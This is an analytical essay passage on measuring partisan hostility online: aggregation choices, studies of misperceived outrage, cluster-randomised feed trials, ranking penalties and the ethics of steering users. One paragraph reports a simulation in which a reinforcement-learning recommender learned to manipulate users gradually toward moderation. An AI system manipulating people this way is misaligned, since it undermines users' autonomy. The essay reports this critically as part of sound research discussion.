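| Share of authors | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
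| Share of posts | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |
| Share of views | 500,000 of 1,300,000 | 38% |

All three numbers are correct. They belong to a family of weighted averages,

$$E = \frac{\sum_p w_p\, s_p}{\sum_p w_p}$$

where s is a post's score (here 1 if it is hostile and 0 if not) and w is its weight. If every post has a weight of 1, the result is the share of posts. If the weight is the number of views, the result is the share of views. Dividing each post's weight by the number of posts its author wrote gives every author the same influence. In this example that produces 2.5%, not 5%, because the fifty hostile authors were hostile only half the time. So even "share of authors" needs a precise definition.

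For the poll worker, the share of authors is the best guide to how many of the people who post might be hostile to her, although it leaves out everyone who only reads. The share of posts is what she would find if she read the whole forum. The share of views is closest to what her neighbours have been reading.

A small group of users can write most of the posts on a platform. *Twitter use predicts substantial changes* reports that 10% of Twitter's users wrote 80% of its tweets, and that they tended to be more interested in politics than other users. Researchers who estimate public mood from tweets have partly adjusted for this. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes a first generation of methods that pooled random tweets and a second that grouped tweets by person before analysing them. Grouping by person makes sense for estimating how a population feels, since it stops prolific users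 from counting hundreds of times, but it makes less sense for describing public talk, because bystanders do encounter those users hundreds of times.

The share of views also depends on the ranking algorithm, so it can change overnight even if people keep writing the same things. William Brady and a new team studied engagement-based ranking around the 2024 US election on Bluesky, a social network where users can choose among feeds. Northwestern University (2026) reports that this ranking amplified toxic political posts and posts that combined group conflict, moral language and emotion. A sample drawn from all posts, regardless of views, would have underestimated how much of this material users saw.

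A share of views still doesn't show how hostile posts were distributed among readers. In the example, 38% could mean that 38% of what each person read was hostile, or that some people read almost nothing but hostile posts while most saw very few. The share also depends on the denominator. If a gardening group has 400 posts, of which four are political and three of those are hostile, the hostile share is 75% of political posts but less than 1% of all posts.

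### When an average can stand for a group

Organisational psychologists face a similar problem when they use employee surveys to score a whole team. Chan (1998), in *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*, sorted their solutions into five composition models, which differ in what the group's score means and what evidence would justify it.

| Model | What the group's score means | What has to be shown |
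|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum or average of members' answers, however much they differ | The average relates to other things as it should |
| Direct consensus | What the members have in common | The members agree |
| Referent-shift consensus | What the members agree their group is like | The members agree when asked about the group |
| Dispersion | How much the members differ | The answers don't form separate clusters, and the spread relates to other things as it should |
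| Process | A process in the group that works like one in an individual | Each important part of the individual process has a counterpart in the group |

If a platform only wants to say how warmly the average forum member feels toward the other party, the additive model is enough. To say that dislike is a shared attitude on the forum, it needs direct consensus. A common index of agreement, which Chan mentions, compares the variance of the members' answers with the variance that random answers would have:

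$$r_{wg} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the answers}}{\text{variance of random answers}}$$

On a seven-point scale, answers chosen at random have a variance of 4. Suppose half of one forum's members answer 3 and half answer 5. The average is 4, the variance is 1 and the index is 0.75, which many researchers would accept as agreement. On a second forum, half answer 1 and half answer 7. The average is still 4, but the variance is 9 and the index falls below zero. The second forum has two groups, and the average describes neither. Chan points out that researchers often confuse this pattern with a group whose members don't agree on anything, and recommends plotting the answers to see whether they form clusters.

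The referent-shift model is the most important one for bystanders. In Chan's example about confidence at work, an employee might agree with only one of the statements "I am confident that I can perform this task" and "I am confident that my team can perform this task". Averaging the first answer over a team gives its members' average self-confidence, which Chan warns is probably a misleading measure of the team's confidence in itself.

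The same thing happens with "I feel cold toward the other party" and "people here feel cold toward the other party". If everyone in a town privately rates the other party at 60 on a feeling thermometer but thinks everyone else would rate it at 20, the town's average attitude is 60 and its perceived attitude is 20. Both are accurate measurements. Someone deciding whether to put up a yard sign for the other party will go by the perceived attitude.

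All five models start with the members of a group, whereas a platform's total starts with posts, so it is at best an additive score for the group's talk. Agreement between two raters about a post doesn't show that the people who encounter such posts agree about anything. To make a claim about what people on the forum feel, or what they think others feel, researchers have to ask them.

Chan also suggests comparing the groups with one another. If a hundred forums all have roughly the same average score, the environment may differ between platforms or towns rather than between forums, in which case averaging by forum would be the wrong choice.

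### What people infer from a feed

People can form a false impression of a group from a handful of posts. Brady and colleagues found that observers overestimate the outrage of individual Twitter authors, then built simulated feeds of ten tweets each. Participants saw only tweets by supporters of their own party. The authors in both feeds had reported almost no outrage, but earlier observers had overestimated the outrage of one feed's authors much more than the other's.

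In study 4, 523 people judged how outraged the members of the network were. In study 5, another 1,013 people judged how the network's members felt about each party and how extreme the network's typical member was.

| Judgement about the network | Strongly over-read feed | Less over-read feed |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 3.53 |
| Warmth toward its own party (0 to 100) | 75.07 | 56.12 |
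| Warmth toward the other party (0 to 100) | 15.64 | 48.23 |
| Ideological extremity (0 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.34 |

The people who posted in the two networks reported being equally calm, but participants thought that people in one network liked their own party 59 degrees more than the other party, and that the gap in the other network was only 8 degrees. Participants in study 5 also rated how appropriate it would be to post new tweets to the network. Both groups rated neutral tweets as more appropriate than outraged ones, but the difference was smaller among people who had seen the strongly over-read feed (Cohen's d = 0.43).

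Brady and colleagues matched the feeds on how outraged authors felt but not on how outraged the tweets sounded, and the strongly over-read feed sounded much angrier. How the posts sounded was therefore enough to change people's beliefs about the group, even though its members were no more outraged. This supports the environment reading. A score for how outraged a post sounds will overestimate its author's outrage, but it may be the right score for predicting how outraged people think everybody is.

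The effects are probably larger than they would be on a real platform, because participants knew nothing about the network except ten tweets they had just read, whereas someone judging her own town has also met her neighbours. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how outraged a whole network "really" is, so the experiments can show that the feeds led to different beliefs but not how wrong either belief was.

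Brady and colleagues also argue that people exaggerate when they judge a group from its posts. Participants judged the angrier-looking network at 5.82, but observers who had rated its tweets one by one gave them an average of 5.30. The researchers found no clear exaggeration for the other feed, but their figures for it are hard to reconcile. The tweets' authors reported an average of 1.35, and observers over-read them by an average of 1.47, which puts the observers' average rating at about 2.8. Participants' judgement of 3.53 would then be a bigger exaggeration than the one for the angrier-looking feed. (The paper's methods section also gives 4.09 in place of 5.30, which seems to be the amount of over-reading, not the average rating.) So it isn't safe to assume that people exaggerate only when a feed looks angry.

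Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, rechecked the calculations for the Institute for Replication, which reanalyses published research. A data-processing error had duplicated some observations in the three studies of individual tweets, but all the reported effects remained after Carriere corrected it. For study 4, Carriere redrew the sample 2,000 times and got an interval of 2.09 to 2.51 points for the difference between the feeds, nearly identical to the original. A reanalysis of study 5 that treated the rating of each new tweet separately also reproduced the main effect on appropriateness. The comment makes the calculations more trustworthy, but it uses the original data, so we still don't know how much the results depend on the particular tweets. Each participant saw only ten of them before making a judgement.

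*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes Brady's plan for a study on a live platform, Bluesky. The study would assign 2,000 US partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks: one ranked by engagement, one chronological, and one that gives less weight to politically extreme users. The outcomes include what participants believe is normal in political discussion. Questions about this have to specify a setting, because a user may well think that insults are normal on Bluesky and unacceptable at work. An answer about the platform shouldn't be treated as an answer about the country.

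### Valid for people but not for places

Validating a score on individuals doesn't establish that its average is valid for a town or a county. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey. One method counted positive words with a widely used dictionary. Counties whose tweets used more positive words tended to report lower life satisfaction, with a correlation of −0.21. A comparison of 2,321 people's Facebook posts with their own survey answers gave a correlation of 0.04, close to zero but in the expected direction.

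Much of the trouble came from three words, "lol", "love" and "good". They made up about a quarter of all the positive words, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. After the researchers removed them, the correlation with county happiness rose from −0.13 to 0.13.

An invented case shows how the sign can flip. Suppose that within every county, people who write "lol" more often are slightly happier than their neighbours. Suppose also that people in poor counties write "lol" more often than people in rich ones, and are less happy because they are poor. The word is then a weak sign of happiness when we compare neighbours, and a sign of unhappiness when we compare counties. (Jaidka and colleagues used different platforms for people and counties, so some of the difference in their results may come from how people write on each.)

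Scores can also work better for places than for people. A model the researchers trained to predict county well-being directly from county language reached correlations between 0.51 and 0.64, while none of the machine-learning methods reached 0.25 for individuals. For example, people in prosperous counties mention taxes and mortgages more, so these words help identify a prosperous county, even though complaining about a mortgage doesn't indicate that a person is happy.

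Hostility scores could go wrong in the same way. Campaigns post more in a county with a close election, so the county may get a high hostility score even though its residents dislike one another no more than people elsewhere do. A platform that wants to compare counties has to validate the score on counties, using a survey that matches its claim. Gallup asked residents about their own lives, which is suitable for estimating how they feel, but a claim about a county's public talk needs a survey about that talk.

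### Harm without a changed reader

Even if a platform found that a set of hostile posts had changed no reader's attitude, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron would think that some of them did harm. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that a decent society assures all its members that they can go to school, shop and work among strangers who will treat them as equals. People depend on this assurance without thinking about it, and it is a public good that many people maintain through their ordinary behaviour.

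Waldron argues that hateful signs and leaflets damage the assurance in two ways. The people they target learn that they can't count on equal treatment, and other people who share the hatred learn that they have company. Neither effect requires anyone to change their mind. A man who walks his daughter past a poster saying that shops shouldn't serve people like them loses some of the assurance even if every shopkeeper in town ignores the poster, because he can't be sure that they will.

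Critics object that this comes down to hurt feelings. They argue that people in a free society have to put up with being upset, and that if the targets' distress were the measure of harm, the most easily offended would decide what others may say. Waldron replies that he is concerned with dignity, meaning a person's standing as an equal member of society, and not with offence, which is how the person reacts. A believer may be deeply offended when someone mocks her religion and still have the same standing as everyone else, while a poster calling for someone's exclusion attacks that person's standing even if they shrug it off.

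The reply is convincing in clear cases like these. It is harder to apply to a measurement, because an assurance depends partly on what people expect, and the only way to find that out is to ask them. But researchers can survey people's expectations without asking about distress. For example, they can ask "If someone threatened you outside a polling station, would you expect bystanders to help?" rather than "Do these posts upset you?"

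Waldron also answers the objection that a single poster can't destroy anything so large. He compares the damage to pollution, where many acts with tiny effects add up to serious harm. This is one reason to measure the total as well as test posts one at a time.

His argument applies only in part to partisan animosity. He writes about attacks on people's basic standing, especially that of vulnerable racial, ethnic and religious minorities, and he uses the argument to defend laws against such attacks. A platform can accept his account of the harm without wanting a law, but it can't assume that every insult to a party causes that harm. Post A, the joke about clowns, doesn't suggest that the other party's voters should have fewer rights. Post C comes much closer because the commentator proposes, without using a rude word, to set their votes aside. In Post B, the voter reports that the assurance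 has already failed her.

### Sampling what people see

To estimate the share of views, researchers should draw a random sample of people and then a random sample of the posts on their screens. A sample from a platform's public stream gives only the share of posts. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study closer to this design, in which 715 American X users installed a browser extension that collected what appeared in their feeds. People who agree to install such software may be unusual, and a browser extension generally misses what they read in a phone app. The results can also go out of date. X's former head of product responded that the company had since changed how it weighted replies and had greatly reduced "ragebait". Researchers can't check this with the old sample, so they need to date their description of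 what people see and repeat the measurement.

The next step is to correct for the rater's mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the sampled posts are really hostile and that a model has the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity as in the example of flagged authors. It will mark 13.5% of the sample as hostile, nearly three times the true share. For a total, unlike for an individual author, this can be put right:

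$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{marked share} - (1 - \text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.05$$

Researchers can estimate the sensitivity and specificity by having trained human coders score a random part of the sample under the environment wording, which asks what a post puts in front of the public. Agreement with coders is better evidence here than for claims about authors or readers, because this claim is about what the posts contain.

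The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. If the model tends to misclassify reports of threats as hostility, its specificity will fall in any week when many voters report being threatened. Coders should therefore score a new sample after major events.

### Asking people what they think is normal

A good sample shows what people could see, but not what they conclude from it. Researchers have to ask a random sample of the community, including people who never use the platform, and keep several questions apart:

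- How warmly do you feel toward supporters of the other party?
- How warmly do most people here feel toward them?
- Would most people here think it acceptable to insult them in public?
- If you supported that party openly, would you expect people here to treat you fairly?

The first question is about the respondent, the second and third are about perceived norms, and the fourth is an attempt to measure assurance in Waldron's sense. Researchers should survey enough of the people the posts target to report their answers separately, because a small group's loss of confidence would hardly show in an average over the whole town.

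With answers from about a hundred communities, a platform can find out which aggregation rule to use. It calculates the hostile share of authors, posts and views for each community and checks which share best predicts the answers about norms. The analysis should allow for respondents' own attitudes, because people who dislike the other party may assume that their neighbours do too. If the hostile share of views predicts perceived norms and the hostile share of authors doesn't, the platform has a reason to report the share of views.

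Surveys can't replace the sample of posts. The experiments with simulated feeds showed that people can badly misjudge what a group feels, so their answers are evidence of how public talk seems to them. Those impressions can also stay the same while the posts people see change. If the hostile share of views fell from 38% to 20% and nobody's idea of what is normal changed, the platform could fairly say that people were seeing fewer hostile posts, but not that the poll worker had reason to feel safer.

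### Randomizing whole communities

Even if a score closely tracks perceived norms, it doesn't show that changing the feed would change those norms. Showing that requires an experiment, and randomly assigning individuals is no longer enough, because people affect one another. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking systems what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. A trial that measures only changes in individual beliefs would miss this change in supply.

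Suppose members of a forum normally see 30 hostile posts a day, and the platform hides two-thirds of them from a randomly chosen half of the members. The hostile authors get fewer replies and write a third less, so untreated members now see 20 hostile posts a day and treated members about 7. Comparing the two groups gives a reduction of 13, but treated members see 23 fewer than they would have without the intervention. The comparison understates the effect because untreated members also see fewer hostile posts. It could instead overstate the effect if authors who lose their audience post more to win it back.

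This is called spillover. When it occurs, a person's outcome depends on everyone's feed and not only on her own, so the effect to estimate is the difference between two whole communities:

$$\text{community effect} = \overline{Y}(\text{everyone gets the new feed}) - \overline{Y}(\text{nobody does})$$

where Y with a bar is the community's average answer, for example about what is normal there. The trials on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge couldn't measure this. Their participants were scattered among millions of users with ordinary feeds, so authors had no reason to write differently.

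To estimate a new feed's effect on the public environment, a platform assigns whole forums, local groups or towns to the new feed or the old one. It then samples posts and surveys members in both sets of communities. Where the community is a place, it also surveys people there who don't use the platform. The communities should share as few members as possible, because someone who belongs to two forums may carry habits from one to the other. Norms may also take months to change, so a short trial could miss a real effect.

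The cost is statistical. Members of the same forum tend to give similar answers, so each extra person adds less information than a stranger would. If m people answer in each forum and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between forums, the sample is worth its size divided by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 200 forums, 50 respondents in each and a ρ of 0.05, the 10,000 respondents are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Surveying ten times as many people in each forum would raise the 2,900 only to about 3,900, so adding forums is much better. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an average effect of 0.027 standard deviations on individuals. To detect a community effect that small, a platform would need about 3,000 forums, although the effect could be larger when everyone's feed changes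 at once.

Few people outside the companies have been able to run an experiment like this. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how independent researchers can change working parts of an open platform such as Bluesky, including its feeds and moderation services. In principle, researchers could offer a new feed to some Bluesky communities and not to others. But Bluesky users choose their own feeds, and if only one member in ten adopted the new one, the experiment would again have a few treated people among many untreated ones.

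## Choosing what a ranking system should optimise

Even a platform with a well-tested score has to decide how much the score should count against everything else it wants from a feed. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, describe how large platforms usually make such decisions. Models predict several things about each post, such as the chance that the user will reply to it, repost it or ask to see less like it. A typical system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results, and the posts with the highest totals go to the top. A score for hostility can enter the same sum as a penalty:

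$$\text{rank value}_p = \sum_k w_k \times \text{prediction}_{k,p} - \lambda \times \text{penalty}_p$$

The weight λ is the amount of expected engagement that the platform will give up to avoid one unit of penalty. Platforms care about losing engagement. Facebook once tried moving down posts that its users considered "bad for the world", and cancelled the change because people used Facebook less.

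The platform has to settle what the penalty measures before it can choose λ sensibly. If the penalty is in degrees on the feeling thermometer, people can at least argue about how many replies a degree is worth, but if it is in points on a codebook that mixes name-calling with emotion, nobody knows what the platform gets in return for the lost replies.

### A target for each reading

Under the author reading, the target is the probability that the author is in some state, given what she wrote:

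$$T_{\text{author}}(p) = P(\text{author is in the state} \mid \text{text of } p)$$

For a state that comes in degrees, such as animosity from 0 to 100, the target is the expected level instead of the probability. Either target can guide an offer of help. Suppose a link to a counselling service does 20 units of good for someone who is depressed and causes 1 unit of annoyance to someone who isn't. If the probability of depression is P, showing the link does more good than harm on average when 20P is greater than 1 − P, or when P is above about 5%. Researchers can also average the estimates over many authors, correct them for known errors and use the result in place of a survey.

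The author target is not by itself a reason to move a post down a feed. Hiding an angry woman's post doesn't make her less angry, and other people encounter her anger only through what she wrote. If her words affect them, that is a reason to use the reader target.

Under the reader reading, the target is the total change that a post is likely to cause in the people who see it:

$$T_{\text{reader}}(p) = \sum_i P(i \text{ sees } p) \times E[\text{effect}_{i,p}]$$

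For each user, the platform multiplies the chance that she will see the post by the expected change in her answer to a survey question, and adds up the results. A total of −10,000 degrees could mean that a million people's answers each fell by a hundredth of a degree, or that 200 people's answers each fell by 50 degrees. A platform that is more concerned about the second case has to give large changes extra weight.

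Under the environment reading, the target is a limit or goal for the whole feed:

$$\text{choose the feed } F \text{ with the highest } V(F) \text{ such that } E(F) \le L$$

Here V is the feed's value to users, E is its hostile share under whichever aggregation rule the platform has chosen, and L is the limit. Nobody can compute this target one post at a time. If the limit is 10%, an insult may be acceptable in a feed where 5% of posts are hostile but would break the limit in a feed already at 10%. Engineers can instead give every hostile post the same penalty and raise it until the feed meets the limit. The right penalty depends on all the other posts, so it changes whenever people start posting differently.

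### Three posts in four orders

The three invented posts show how much the choice matters. Post A is the campaign's joke about clowns, Post B is the voter's report of a threat, and Post C is the calm proposal not to certify the other party's wins. Suppose someone has measured everything a platform could want to know about the posts.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating under the original codebook (1 to 3) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
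| Author's felt animosity (0 to 100) | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Change in a reader's warmth per view, in degrees | −0.01 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Views | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Total cooling, in degree-views | 10,000 | 0 | 2,500 |

A degree-view is one degree of cooling from one view, so the last row is the cooling per view multiplied by the number of views. The platform could now put the posts in four different orders.

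| Basis for the penalty | Largest penalty | Middle | Smallest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook rating | A | B | C |
| Author's felt animosity | B | C | A |
| Effect per view | C | A | B |
| Total effect | A | C | B |

Each post ranks worst on at least one basis. The codebook and the total effect both rank Post A worst, but they agree only because Post A had a million views, which don't affect its codebook score. With 100,000 views, Post A would have caused 1,000 degree-views of cooling, and Post C would have been the most harmful. A platform that checked only its worst post might mistake this agreement for evidence that the codebook predicts harm.

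The effect per view and the total effect are both versions of the reader target, but they suit different decisions. The effect per view is the right measure when the software fills the next slot on one user's screen. Showing her a recipe instead of Post C spares her 0.05 degrees of cooling, and showing it instead of Post A spares her 0.01. The total effect is more useful for deciding which post a moderator should look at first. If the software used the total effect to fill individual slots, it would penalise Post A for its popularity even though each showing does little harm.

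For the environment, suppose the platform wants less name-calling. Only Post A contains any, so name-calling comes from one author in three, but Post A gets about 94% of the views. If the platform cuts Post A to 100,000 views, its share falls to 62.5%. The cooling from Post A falls to 1,000 degree-views, while the 2,500 from Post C are unchanged because Post C contains no name-calling.

The 62.5% figure applies if nothing takes Post A's place. If either recipes or posts like Post C fill the 900,000 empty slots, name-calling falls to 9.4% of views. But posts like Post C would also add 45,000 degree-views of cooling, more than four times as much as Post A caused. A platform that tracked only the share of name-calling would rate the two outcomes as equally good.

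### The penalty in the experiment on X

Piccardi and colleagues had to turn their AAPA score into an actual movement in people's feeds. Their software left a post alone if it expressed fewer than four of the eight attitudes. It moved any other post down by

$$\text{position} \times \text{score} \times 10$$

places, where position is the post's place in the feed as X delivered it and score is the number of attitudes the post expressed.

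| Position on X | Attitudes expressed | Places moved down | New position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 | 82 |
| 2 | 8 | 160 | 162 |
| 5 | 8 | 400 | 405 |
| 10 | 4 | 400 | 410 |

This rule treats the number of attitudes in a post as an amount of harm. It would be accurate if a post with eight attitudes did twice as much damage as a post with four, if a post with three did none, and if social distrust were as damaging as support for violence. Any of these assumptions could be true, but they need testing. Sorting posts by score, as Jia and colleagues did in their downranked feed, assumes only that posts with higher scores do more harm.

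A post's position on X also affects the result in a way that has little to do with harm. In the last two rows of the table, the post with four attitudes ends up below the post with all eight only because X had placed it lower.

The details of the rule probably made little difference in the experiment. Half the participants viewed fewer than 94 posts in a day, and a penalised post could land within the first 94 only if X had put it first or second. For most people, then, posts with four or more attitudes practically disappeared. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of practically hiding such posts, but almost no evidence that a score of 8 deserves twice the penalty of a score of 4. A platform that wants a graded penalty should estimate the effect per view separately for each number of attitudes and set the penalties accordingly.

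Designers should also check whether the eight attitudes deserve equal weight. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues estimated how much colder a reader would feel if every political post she saw expressed a particular attitude. The confidence interval was 4 to 27 degrees for opposition to bipartisan cooperation and 3 to 13 degrees for partisan animosity. The midpoint of the first range is about twice that of the second, but the ranges overlap and the analysis wasn't randomised, so the true effects could be equal.

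Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants about the other seven attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. None changed significantly in either experiment after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. A platform that adopts this penalty therefore has evidence that the penalty makes people slightly warmer toward the other party, but no comparable evidence that it reduces support for violence or for ignoring elections, although both count toward the score.

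The effect on time spent on the platform is also uncertain. People who saw fewer AAPA posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in the control group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, few companies would ignore a loss of about 10% when choosing λ.

### Does a reader target steer people?

Some critics would object to a reader target even if a platform could measure every effect perfectly, because such a target turns citizens' political feelings into something for a company to adjust. Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, makes this case against bridging-based ranking. He compares it with deliberative polls, in which a varied group of citizens spends a few days discussing an issue with a moderator and experts. These polls also tend to reduce polarization, but participants leave with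 opinions they have thought about and can endorse, whereas a user whose feed quietly improves her view of the other party has done no such thinking. Clyde also fears that a system that rewards agreement will silence views that ought to divide people, and asks whether climate campaigners should have to soften bad news.

Jia told Northeastern Global News that participants in the experiment on X couldn't notice the reranking, and that the researchers removed nothing because they were wary of censorship concerns. Hiding the change was good experimental design, but in a permanent product it would be a reason to object, because people can't dispute an influence they don't know about. Downranking can also have much the same effect as removal, since readers are unlikely to reach a post 400 places down a feed. In the earlier experiments on a prepared feed, Jia and colleagues found that downranking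 and removal didn't make participants feel that free speech was under threat. This is only mildly reassuring, because people may not object to the removal of posts they never knew about.

The risk is greater if the system learns from people's attitudes. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) reports a simulation in which a program chose what to show artificial users and was rewarded for reducing polarization. It learned to start by showing far-right users a mixture of content, which revealed what they would click on. It then showed them right-wing content until they were likely enough to click on something more moderate. It used the same gradual approach on the far left. It had the most difficulty with these users, because pushing them too fast made them dissatisfied and likely to leave. The simulation can't show how real people would respond,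 but it shows that a program can learn to manipulate users without being told to, even when its goal sounds benign.

The AAPA penalty is much cruder because it follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn what works on a particular person. A platform can keep it that way by using experiments on readers to decide which kinds of post to penalise, while never using an individual's survey answers as a reward for the software. This doesn't answer Clyde, but it prevents the worst version of what he fears.

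A ranking system could also aim to change readers as little as possible. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) looks for ways to make recommendations without changing or manipulating people's preferences. Applied to readers' scores, this aim would penalise a post that warms people by 0.05 degrees as much as one that cools them by 0.05. It would also penalise a good argument that changed people's minds, which many users would consider a loss.

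### Is engagement ranking already steering?

Defenders of reader targets reply that platforms have no neutral feed to leave alone. Bernstein and colleagues argue that every ranking system contains a view of which posts are good. Ranking by engagement favours whatever individuals find enjoyable and stimulating, and it can work against their own values. For example, Americans generally value positive emotions over negative ones, but other people's angry or fearful posts influence them more. Discussing their own experiment, Piccardi and colleagues likewise note that platforms already intervene in people's feeds.

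*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. In a 2023 experiment on X, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative, including on the war in Ukraine. According to Nature Asia, the algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and demoted traditional news outlets. Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the change, apparently because people had started to follow conservative activists while it was on.

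An engagement-based feed can change political opinions without anyone having chosen the direction. But the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* found no change in partisanship or in affective polarization, which is roughly what the AAPA penalty is meant to reduce. The experiment therefore gives more support to the claim that engagement ranking steers people than to the claim that it makes them dislike the other party.

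Piccardi and colleagues found that participants liked 5.07% of the political posts they viewed and 4.29% of the others. Engagement ranking could therefore still spread AAPA posts, because a system that favours likes will show more political posts overall. AAPA posts don't seem to have an advantage of their own, since participants liked them less often than other political posts.

I don't think the reply fully meets the objection. If engagement ranking changes people's opinions, a platform can't defend it as the neutral option, and a company that knows about the effect and keeps the ranking for the revenue is partly responsible for that effect. But it doesn't follow that the company may choose a direction and deliberately move opinions that way. A system designed to change an attitude will usually do so more effectively than one that changes it by accident, so there is more reason to ask who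 chose the aim and whether users agreed to it.

### When people have a good reason to feel colder

The steering objection applies even when the platform's goal is good, but Kreiss and McGregor question the goal itself. To see why, suppose that Post B did cool readers, by 0.06 degrees per view. A reader target would then penalise it more per view than Post C, and the prediction behind the penalty would be correct. The platform would be hiding a true report of intimidation because the report made people think less of the side the intimidation came from.

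Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that polarization often increases when a group with less power demands equality, because this threatens the status of the groups above it. Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence and racism, and earlier movements for racial equality all provoked an intense backlash, yet they have been central to making the United States a multiracial democracy. A platform that had minimised polarization during the civil rights era might have worked against the marchers. Kreiss and McGregor conclude that platforms "should be solving for democracy, not polarization".

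They accept that polarization can become dangerous, for example when people stop seeing their opponents as legitimate or no longer trust them to hold free elections. By that standard, Post C is by far the worst of the three, because it proposes to ignore the other party's victories. Post B is a complaint about someone who tried to stop a person from voting.

The historical examples show that some polarization accompanies progress, but they don't show that most hostile posts contribute to it. Post A's joke about clowns, for example, doesn't advance anyone's equality. The argument counts strongly against making warmth toward the other party the only target, but it doesn't rule out reducing partisan animosity. Bernstein and colleagues ask when a platform should move down speech that increases partisan animosity and when it should amplify it, but they leave the question open.

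Jonathan Stray, who later led the six-month trial of new feeds, offers a middle position. Interviewed by Hendrix (2021) in *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?*, he discusses a paper whose goal is to make conflict more constructive instead of suppressing it. That goal is closer to what most people want from politics, but it is harder to turn into a formula. A platform could, for example, penalise posts that make readers less willing to accept a lost election and ignore posts that only make them angrier. It would need its own experiments to find the posts to penalise, since the experiment on X found no significant change in support for undemocratic practices.

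### Letting users choose

If the problem is that a company chooses what its users should feel, one solution is to let the users choose. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension for X with a library of 78 values that users can move up or down in their feeds. It argues that ranking systems need to balance many competing values, not optimise one at a time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a similar idea with a smaller set of basic human values, and reports that users could recognise the values in their feeds and rearrange the feeds to match their ideals. Both systems score what posts express, so a platform can show fewer insults to a user who asks for fewer, without having to predict how the insults would affect her.

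The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends optimising feeds for long-term user value, and rejects the idea that people must choose between today's default feeds and chronological ones. The platform must still define value, but it can do so by asking people whether they are glad they spent the time, instead of assuming that a click means they are.

User control answers the steering objection well, because someone who has asked for a change in her feed has agreed to it. It protects bystanders much less. The poll worker whom strangers accuse of fraud can't adjust her neighbours' settings. If half of them choose feeds full of accusations against her, user control gives them what they asked for without making her any safer. Most people also never change a default, so the company's choice will still decide what most users see.

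### Rules about conduct

A platform can also give up claims about psychology altogether. Instead of predicting how a post will affect people, it makes rules about what posts may do and moves down the ones that break them:

$$T_{\text{conduct}}(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ breaks a published rule} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The three posts might fare as follows under some simple rules.

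| Rule | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't insult a party or its supporters | Breaks it | Complies | Complies |
| Don't threaten people over their politics | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Don't call for the rejection of valid election results | Complies | Complies | Breaks it |

Posts A and C would move down and Post B would stay where it is. None of the four orders based on the invented measurements treats A and C alike while leaving B alone, though both versions of the reader target come close. The man who threatened the voter would have broken the second rule if he had made the threat online, but reporting a threat doesn't break it.

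These rules are much easier to validate than a reader target. The platform needs evidence that its software applies them as trained people would, including to quotations, jokes and reports, but it doesn't need an experiment on a thousand readers. An author can also see which rule she is said to have broken and argue that she didn't, which she couldn't do with a prediction that her post will lower strangers' warmth by a twentieth of a degree.

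Platforms already have rules of this kind in their community guidelines. Bernstein and colleagues point out that moderation focuses on individual violations serious enough to remove, which leaves out many posts that are more ambiguous. A ranking system can use gentler measures for milder violations. Post A hardly deserves deletion, but a platform might reasonably choose not to show it to a million people.

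Parts of the original AAPA codebook are close to a conduct rule. A platform could take the score for partisan animosity, drop the points for emotion, call the rest "partisan name-calling" and promise only to show less of it. Most of the evidence it would then need is that its scores agree with those of trained coders.

The words in a rule still need definitions. Crooked Timber's *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy* (2024) responds to the researcher Nate Matias, who objected to the word "toxicity" because it has no agreed meaning. "Don't be toxic" would therefore be a poor rule. "Don't insult a party or its supporters" is better, though people will still disagree about whether sarcasm counts as an insult.

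A platform also has to say why it has a rule. If the reason is that insults make people hate each other, the platform is making a claim about readers and needs experiments to support it. It can instead make the moral claim that its users owe each other a minimum of respect, whatever effect an insult has. People can accept or reject that claim without data, just as a town council can forbid its members to shout at one another without measuring whether shouting changes votes.

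Rules about manners have a political drawback, however. Kreiss and McGregor complain that platforms often retreat to promoting civil discourse to avoid taking sides between movements for equality and the backlash against them. A rule against insults falls more heavily on angry people, some of whom have good reason to be angry. It also allows terrible proposals if they are worded politely.

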